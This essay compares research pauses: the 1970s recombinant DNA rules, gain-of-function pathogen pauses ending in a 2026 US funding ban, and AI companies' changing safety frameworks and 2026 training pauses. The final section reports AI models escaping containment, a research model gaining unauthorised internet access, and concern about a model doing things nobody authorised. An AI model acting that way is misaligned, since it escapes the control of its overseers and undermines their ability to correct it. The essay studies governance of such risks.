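Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, led the most direct test. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents. Their team inserted its complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. Infected mice make antibodies against polyoma, so blood tests would show whether the viral DNA had passed from the bacteria into the mice and started an infection. This was very close to the danger that had motivated the ban on Type 2 experiments, which was that a gut bacterium could deliver a tumour virus.

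Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect any mice, whether swallowed or injected. The team did cause infections by injecting DNA or bacterial viruses that carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, because a mouse cell can recover a complete viral genome from such a pair. These were still far less infectious than polyoma itself.

Most biologists found this reassuring, because putting the virus's DNA into bacteria had made it much less dangerous than the ordinary virus, which laboratories already handled. Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the result with paired copies, because viral DNA had caused infections by a route that does not exist in nature. The experiment supports the majority on how large the risk was, at least for this virus. The team did not test other hosts or toxin genes, so the experiment does not show how risky those are.

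The timing makes it hard to credit these experiments with the first relaxation. NIH required very strict containment for them, and a Maryland resident sued to stop them before a court let them go ahead in 1978. The main results appeared in print in early 1979, a few months after NIH issued the revised guidelines. NIH did not propose its formal programme of risk research until April 1979. Fredrickson acknowledges in his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

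### Evidence or competition

Berg, Fredrickson and Talbot all describe biologists as starting with strict rules because they knew little, then relaxing them as evidence came in. Walters estimates that the episode delayed research by no more than two or three years. By early 1979 even Singer, who had been among the first to urge caution, complained that NIH was moving too slowly.

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, rejects this account. Her *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (online 2016) traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain, and her book *Molecular Politics* (1994) develops the argument. She argues that a great deal of scientific uncertainty remained throughout, so the evidence alone could not have dictated the relaxation of the controls. She points instead to a changed political setting, in which a biotechnology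 industry was growing, governments worried about losing ground to other countries, and pressure for deregulation was increasing. She also argues that Asilomar had already defined the problem as a technical one for biologists to solve.

Businesses and universities had a commercial interest in recombinant DNA. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, written during the controversy, describes molecular biologists giving briefings on Wall Street. General Electric already held three patents, and Stanford and the University of California had applied for others.

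Wright's best evidence is the comparison with Britain, whose advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. From 1976 to 1978, British policy differed from American policy, although scientists in both countries could read the same research. This difference shows that who sits on a committee can affect the rules. The two policies converged after 1978, as worries about international competition grew. The convergence is harder to interpret, because either shared evidence or shared commercial pressure would have produced it.

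The disputes inside the NIH committee also give Wright some support. In September 1979 the committee voted to exempt most work with K-12. One member, a Harvard microbiologist, objected that several questions raised at Falmouth were still unanswered and that each exemption created pressure for the next. In December the committee considered a plan to copy pieces of the foot-and-mouth disease virus at an isolated government laboratory on Plum Island, New York, and send them to a company's P2 laboratory near San Francisco. According to the same member, the visiting experts never mentioned the previous year's outbreak near the island laboratory. The committee learned of it from a non-scientist member after the vote.

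Both accounts explain part of what happened. The evidence from Falmouth and the discovery of introns gave NIH good reason to relax the rules for K-12 in 1978, so that step was mostly learning rather than drift. The later changes came faster and covered more kinds of work while the safety research was still under way, so competition and impatience probably played a larger part in them. But if commercial pressure had decided everything, NIH would probably not have kept its committee and its compulsory rules when leading scientists wanted to drop them. The absence of harm since then does not settle the dispute, because the decision to relax the rules could have turned out well by luck.

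### A test without a large hazard

The episode shows that scientists can stop some of their work, agree on rules and revise them. But the feared hazard proved to be very small, so we can't tell from this case whether containment would have held against something truly dangerous. Nobody knows how many disasters the rules prevented, if any.

Grace asks what would have happened if the organisms had been as dangerous as people feared. She thinks the precautions would have helped, but cannot say how much. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of escape. This halves the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but only delays the disaster by about a month if the organism would destroy civilisation.

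It is also unclear whether the scientists would have extended the moratorium if the danger had looked greater. They had been willing to put a few experiments off limits, but many wanted to return to work and keep legislators out of their field, and some believed that nobody should ever restrict science. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that their colleagues tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Robert Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, told Grace that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own research had been at stake.

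Grace studied the case for lessons that might help people who worry about advanced AI. She found the risks similarly speculative and hard to assess, but the biologists were dealing with experiments they could do immediately rather than a danger that might be fifteen years away. They also had little money at stake in 1974. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom she cites, suspects that such a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today because scientific fields are larger and commercial pressure is stronger.

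## Gain-of-function research: from pause to prohibition

Researchers who make pathogens more dangerous have faced four stops since 2012, and their rules have mostly become stricter, unlike the rules for recombinant DNA research, which loosened after biologists stopped that work once in the 1970s. In July 2026 the US government went from pausing the riskiest of this pathogen research to refusing to fund it at all.

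| Stop | Work covered | What was to end it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' moratorium, January 2012 | Making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals | Agreement on safeguards, with no formal test | Planned for 60 days, lasted a year |
| US funding pause, October 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible through the air | A new government policy | Just over three years at the health department |
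| US suspension, May 2025 | "Dangerous" work with any pathogen or toxin | A new policy, due within 120 days | Still in force in August 2026 |
| US funding ban, July 2026 | Work that aims at or seriously risks any of seven outcomes, if it could badly harm society | Nothing, though the White House must review the policy at least every four years | Open-ended |

### The ferret experiments

The US government paid for both of the 2011 experiments that made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Ron Fouchier ran one in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, ran the other. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work, though it had no power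 to enforce this. In March 2012 the board reversed itself and supported full publication of both revised papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the controversy showed that the United States had no general policy for research that could create a pandemic pathogen. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced their moratorium in January 2012, while the argument continued. They defended their work as safe and important, and stopped because of the "intense public debate", whereas Berg's group had said in 1974 that its own work was worrying. They also promised not to experiment with live viruses that already spread between ferrets.

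About ten months later, three leading influenza researchers argued that the conditions for resuming had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The signatories ended the moratorium in January 2013. By then NIH had shown researchers draft funding rules, but it didn't issue the final version until February.

Those rules required officials above NIH, in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to approve any project likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. A project had to meet seven criteria. The most important, in Epstein's view, was that the new virus could also evolve naturally, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never appear in nature, studying it protects hardly anyone, and it could cause an outbreak only by getting out of the research programme. The 2013 rules therefore already contained a small prohibition, since they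 ruled out making such a virus however secure the laboratory was.

### The funding pause of 2014

The next pause followed accidents in 2014 at the CDC and NIH, including forgotten smallpox vials and influenza samples contaminated with H5N1. None involved a virus that researchers had made more dangerous, but they happened in laboratories that should have had the best procedures in the country. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks. A rival group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential and could be done safely.

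On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for the work. According to the U.S. government's questions and answers, it halted contract work already under way but asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* exempted tests on naturally occurring viruses, unless researchers could expect the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

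The pause affected few projects. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The institute had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year, according to an earlier note from the same service, so the effect was probably confined to a narrow field, though it was considerable there. Kawaoka told NPR (2014) that he would have to pause H5N1 studies the government had already approved, and that he needed NIH's advice on whether the pause covered other projects.

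The pause was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy. This was a real exit condition, and the government met it, although slowly. The process included two international symposia, Gryphon Scientific's risk assessment and recommendations from NSABB. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted a review process based on it that December. Each department had to write its own process before it could resume funding. Only HHS did, so the pause formally stayed in force at the other departments.

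### Four reviews in seven years

Under the 2017 process, HHS reviewed proposals to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that was now likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt.

Epstein counts four proposals that reached the review in seven years. HHS approved two from the pause period, after changes to reduce the risk and increase the benefit. It funded only the harmless parts of the third, and in 2024 it turned down the fourth. The reviewers were therefore stricter than their critics suggest. Britschgi (2025), for example, writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel let almost everything proceed unmodified.

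The bigger problem was that little research reached review. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of the 361 biosafety professionals who answered said their institution did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but if not, most of the relevant work was escaping review.

The definition explains part of this. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, a 2022 article in *Science*, objected that a virus doesn't have to be highly virulent to cause a disaster. COVID-19 killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected and still overwhelmed health systems. The procedure also explains part of it, because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to send it for review. HHS did not publish how many proposals researchers withdrew after agencies referred them, so outsiders can't tell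 whether the process also discouraged applications.

The best-known dispute over such a decision concerned NIH's grant for bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there took spike proteins, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, from several bat coronaviruses and put them on another. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 process covered the work, but told the researchers to stop and report to it if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who directed NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein traces the disagreement to the term "gain-of-function," which Paul used for any research that made a virus more harmful and Fauci used for research that required the special review.

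### A policy replaced the day before it began

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy meant to fix several of these problems. It lowered the threshold from high virulence to "moderate to severe disease" and extended the rules to research that helps a pathogen evade existing immunity. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy would have sent more studies to special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the government's rules, gave it an A minus. Epstein mainly criticizes it for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle. It also let the funding agencies decide which projects needed the stricter review.

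The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The order also called for guidance on suspending "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. Two days later NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research.

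The 2 September deadline passed without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts until it let him go in August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. He said officials had been arguing over how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. The policy came more than ten months late. The order did not end the suspension if officials missed their deadline, so researchers bore the burden of the delay.

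In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects, and even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the choice of projects. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, according to a *Science* report translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. Almost none involved work on viruses, although such work had prompted the order.

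Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce critic of the field, accuses the NIH staff who manage virology grants of having "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their projects. He says dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses qualified. Britschgi offers no confirmation from inside NIH, and the staff may have been confused, since researchers and NIH's own policy office reportedly struggled to apply the criteria consistently. But confusion alone would probably have put more virus projects on the list by mistake, so Ebright's charge is plausible.

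### The ban of July 2026

The new policy replaced the 2024 one and its predecessors. Earlier rules mostly started from particular agents or from the chance of a human pandemic. The ban can apply to any biological agent, including those that harm only animals or crops, if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
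2. disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or a vaccine against it;
3. making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing the species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The U.S. Government's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product.

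Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must declare in writing whether the project falls under the ban or into the borderline "potential" category. For a borderline project, the researcher and a committee of at least five people at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and committee add a risk mitigation plan. The independent board then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. Board members must have no conflicts of interest, and the government must publish their names.

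Agency heads can ask for a decision within 30 days if the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. Unlike in 2014, they have no stated power to waive the ban.

If approved research appears to be turning into the forbidden kind, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result of this kind can lose funding for up to five years, the same penalty as for a false declaration. The board may audit at most 25% of the declarations that a project is harmless, and the policy sets no minimum.

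Until Congress passes a law on privately funded work, a university that receives federal life-sciences money can use private money for a forbidden experiment, though it must report the work every year. The gap is large. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

Computer research is exempt until someone plans to make the pathogen that the software helped design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of prohibiting funding for it.

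### Defining what is forbidden

The seven outcomes come from a 2012 policy on research that others could misuse. Under that policy, officials looked more closely at a project if it used one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and was likely to produce one of the outcomes. The 2026 policy uses nearly the same list of outcomes to decide what the government will not fund, and drops the restriction to the 15 agents. The 2012 policy covered research that made a vaccine less effective only if the research had no clinical or agricultural justification. The 2026 policy replaces that qualification with a general footnote about weighing medical benefits against harm.

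Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, tested how well such criteria work. Of the 20,099 papers they found with the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract, they judged that only 15 described experiments dangerous in the sense of the seven outcomes. Nearly three quarters of the papers were about mutations in human genes, for example in cancer, and did not mention a microbe. Searching for the phrase also misses most of the relevant work. In 62 other experiments, researchers moved a gene linked to disease into a different microbe, and only 12 of the resulting papers used the term.

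The team then asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, to classify 22 papers on altered viruses. They agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, and split on the other seven. On these figures, two specialists picked at random would disagree on about one paper in five. The real level of disagreement is probably higher, because two of them saw the verdict of the third, the most experienced, before giving their own. All three also had the finished papers, whereas a funding agency has only a proposal.

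Critics of every version of these rules have objected that nobody can know in advance what an experiment will produce. Epstein replies that any rule about future experiments has to rely on forecasts, and that the only alternative is to "unreasonably anticipate" the result. He is right that waiting for the result would defeat the purpose of the rules. But a wrong forecast now has more serious consequences. Under the earlier policies it led to an unnecessary review or a missed one, while under the ban it can end a project or a laboratory's funding.

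The boundary between the forbidden and borderline categories is especially unclear. Work is forbidden if it has a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes, and borderline if it "could potentially" lead to one. The policy defines "potential" as a non-trivial likelihood but doesn't define "substantial risk". The American Society for Microbiology (2026) calls the distinction "ambiguous as written".

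### The arguments over the ban

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argues that some research is too risky to pursue at all. When Trump signed the executive order, Bhattacharya said such work protects no one from pandemics and might cause one by accident. He has also written that funding agencies will no longer be able to evaluate their own work. This is the strongest part of his case because it addresses what went wrong after 2017.

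It also answers an objection from Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, who asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill. But an independent board could have filled that gap without a ban. Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society argues for containment in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. He says the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk losing research that helps prevent and treat disease.

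Others defend the experiments for what we can learn from them. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, point out that giving cells new functions helped show that genes are made of DNA and later produced synthetic insulin. These examples are a good reason not to ban everything called gain-of-function, but the policy doesn't do that, and making insulin doesn't make a bacterium more dangerous. Defenders of the forbidden experiments need examples in which making a pathogen more dangerous led to a vaccine or a drug, and there is no broad agreement on how often that has happened.

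Some supporters of tighter control are uneasy too. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Much depends on the agencies' guidance, for which the policy gives a deadline of 120 days in one place and 180 days in another.

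### Work that moves or never starts

The Congressional Research Service warned after the 2014 pause that researchers might leave the field or move their experiments to countries with fewer restrictions. In 2025 it added that a funding ban could push work into private laboratories. It presented these as risks, not observed effects, and there is still little evidence for them. The incentive is clear enough, though, because American funding gave the US government some influence over an experiment in Rotterdam, and a laboratory can escape that influence by finding another funder.

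There is better evidence that stops affect work they were not meant to cover. The 2014 pause left Kawaoka's other projects in doubt, and in 2025 NIH suspended the antibody studies. NIH suspended at least several more projects after the first 40. Godbold and colleagues think it likely that scientists now hesitate to propose important research on how pathogens spread and cause disease, but this is an informed guess. Counting applications before and after each stop would be a much better test, though it would still miss the experiments that researchers never seriously considered.

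### Why containment lost ground

Experience gradually reassured people about recombinant DNA, because the feared harm would probably have shown up somewhere among the thousands of laboratories using it. Experience is much less reassuring about a virus that might kill millions, because a laboratory could work for decades without an escape and still be too dangerous. Experts' estimates of that risk differed by a factor of millions, and more years of safe work would not have settled the argument.

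The process for sorting the work had also lost credibility. Containment depends on recognising the dangerous projects, and only four reviews in seven years suggested that the funding agencies were not finding them. The dispute over the Wuhan grant then turned a technical question about definitions into a political one. Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who wrote the ban, have both asserted that gain-of-function research created the COVID-19 virus, but the evidence does not establish this. One can still support the ban without sharing their belief, by arguing that a small chance of a pandemic outweighs a disputed benefit.

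The ban also had few powerful opponents, which probably helped. The biotechnology industry had a growing interest in looser rules for recombinant DNA, whereas the 2014 pause affected only 18 grants and contracts and the first round of suspensions in 2025 affected only 40 projects.

The government still relies on containment for most other work with pathogens. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, now almost 50 years old, with a policy that covers all biohazards. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would strengthen the role of local biosafety committees and remove "red tape for low-risk research".

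## How AI companies have revised their safety rules and paused

An AI company writes its own safety framework and can change it whenever its leaders agree, whereas governments wrote the rules for dangerous pathogens and researchers sometimes waited years for officials to change them. Anthropic revised its framework eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, about once every four months, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). NIH amended its recombinant DNA guidelines even more often around 1980, but it gave the public at least 30 days to comment on each change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public may first see the new version on the day it takes effect.

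### The promise to pause and its escape clause

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models. The promise had an exception. Williams and Freund trace that exception through the later versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

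In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception to include ordinary competitors. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate.

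Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 also relaxed some of the rules on testing. Under the 2023 rules, a model would have moved to ASL-3 if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and run unaided. From 2024, this ability only prompted more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3. This is a judgement about the hazard, so the change may have been learning rather than drift, although the changelog gives no data to support the judgement.

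Anthropic also dropped its sixfold safety margin between the warning point and the threshold, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support an exact number. Uncertainty led to a looser rule in this case, whereas the CDC advises laboratories to be more cautious when they lack data. To partly make up for the change, Anthropic now had to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds, instead of relying on a fixed list of tests.

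Anthropic made two more changes shortly before it first had to apply ASL-3. On 31 March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. On 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) than from theft.

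That argument is reasonable, but two of the best-known leaks of model weights probably came from people with legitimate access. The timing also makes it look as if Anthropic was fitting the standard to what it could achieve.

Some revisions made Anthropic's policy stricter. In 2024 the company added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI development, and in 2025 it added one for models that could help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

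### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the promise to pause and the series of increasingly strict ASLs for future models. The company still uses the term ASL-3 for safeguards it already has in place, and it did not weaken any of them.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model show that even people backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to SL4 on RAND's scale, enough to stop a standard operation by a leading state agency. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research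 and detailed records of its AI development, but not SL4, which its old policy had set as a future requirement.

Version 3.0 also removed the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised to explain in writing, once a model reached that point, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new version also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing as a possible category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals. Dropping cyber operations looks unfortunate in hindsight, because six months later a cybersecurity threshold helped trigger a pause at OpenAI. Anthropic still blocks some cyber tasks in its public models.

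In return, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from its released models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic must also explain in the report why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but "not hard commitments".

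A promise to delay survives in a few situations that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a model of the research-automating kind, and clearly no competitor is close to one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good.
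- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic has promised to wait if it is far ahead or if all its rivals are careful. It has no obligation to stop in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation that worries most people.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it made clear that it might pause even when none of these promises applied, and by version 3.4 it "would strongly consider" doing so. In May it raised the ability a model needs to meet the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, from significantly helping an expert-backed team, as in the February wording, to replacing a scarce, world-leading specialist. It also lowered the level of harm required, from far worse than COVID-19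 to comparable with it.

The July revision dealt with the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic specified that a steady pace would not count, even if AI tools were the only thing preventing a slowdown.

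### The charge of a broken promise

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

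Anthropic also gave practical reasons in its announcement. It had expected the thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and other companies to act. In biology, however, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time they came in, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and RAND considered the highest level of security impossible for now. Anthropic could have defined the higher ASLs to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

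Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Any policy that lets a company classify its own models has this flaw, although Anthropic did apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 when it was unsure whether the model required it.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He said Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. Judged only on the policy's wording, Karnofsky's defence is fair for the period after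 October 2024 but weaker for the first year, when the exception applied only if a global catastrophe was imminent.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later came to see it more favourably. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and disclosing a high risk in a Risk Report will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer honesty about its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also value the information about models that are not publicly available, though Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work.

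### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added clauses about competitors before Anthropic dropped its promise.

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 revision, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said it might not adopt them unless other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025, it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended its rules on models that might resist human control.

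In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached more conditions to this than Google DeepMind did. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. In the same revision OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, while Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction on manipulation that year.

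In 2026 OpenAI also began to ask for more evidence before training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

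### Whether the rules drifted

The promises to pause and to reach SL4 weakened without new evidence that the hazard was smaller. When Anthropic changed its rules in February 2026, its models had come closer to the thresholds. The company gave competition as its main reason and did not argue that powerful models were safer than it had thought. By contrast, when NIH relaxed its rules for *E. coli* K-12 in 1978, it could cite the Falmouth meeting and the discovery of introns as evidence of a smaller hazard.

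Anthropic was responding to a choice it expected to face, between pausing and falling behind, that competition had not yet forced on it. Preparing early is sensible, and changing a rule before it applies is more honest than changing it afterward. But Anthropic also gave up the promise before testing whether it could keep it or whether its rivals would have followed.

The change is clearest in how the policy treats risks that competitors already impose. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out lowering a model's safety level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous. Version 3.0 of its policy lets the company argue that its own models add little to the existing danger, if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the report. If several companies reason this way, one careless developer can lead all of them to weaken their rules.

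So far, companies have weakened only their promises about the future. Anthropic's existing safeguards against biological weapons have become stronger since 2023, partly because its first policy required them. The evidence is less reassuring for the next level of safeguards, which are more expensive and which no company has promised to build if its rivals don't.

### The stops of 2026

The companies began pausing some of their work within months of these revisions. The table lists the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between August and November 2026. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data.

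| Stop | Trigger | Scope | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Resumed after 11 days |
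| OpenAI, announced 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A version that meets OpenAI's standard |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | A decision to require better security and alignment, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model | January at the earliest |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Misuse classifiers below the standard the company wanted | General release of new frontier models | Better classifiers |
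| Anthropic, announced 30 November | An experiment in slowing AI's improvement of AI | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days after training |

In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two triggers for the pause, a threshold in its framework and an accident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described it too broadly as a pause in frontier training.

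The September stop covered more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what the company has changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes directly fix weaknesses that the summer's escapes had exposed.

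During that pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so the company also had a political reason to look careful.

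Other pressures make OpenAI's motives hard to separate. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that employees had resigned and former researchers had issued widely shared warnings before Sam Altman, the chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing some training can free chips for customers, so OpenAI's own pauses may have been easier for the company than they would have been when demand was lower.

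Anthropic's delay of pretraining had no such trigger. The company moved the start from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said the company might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

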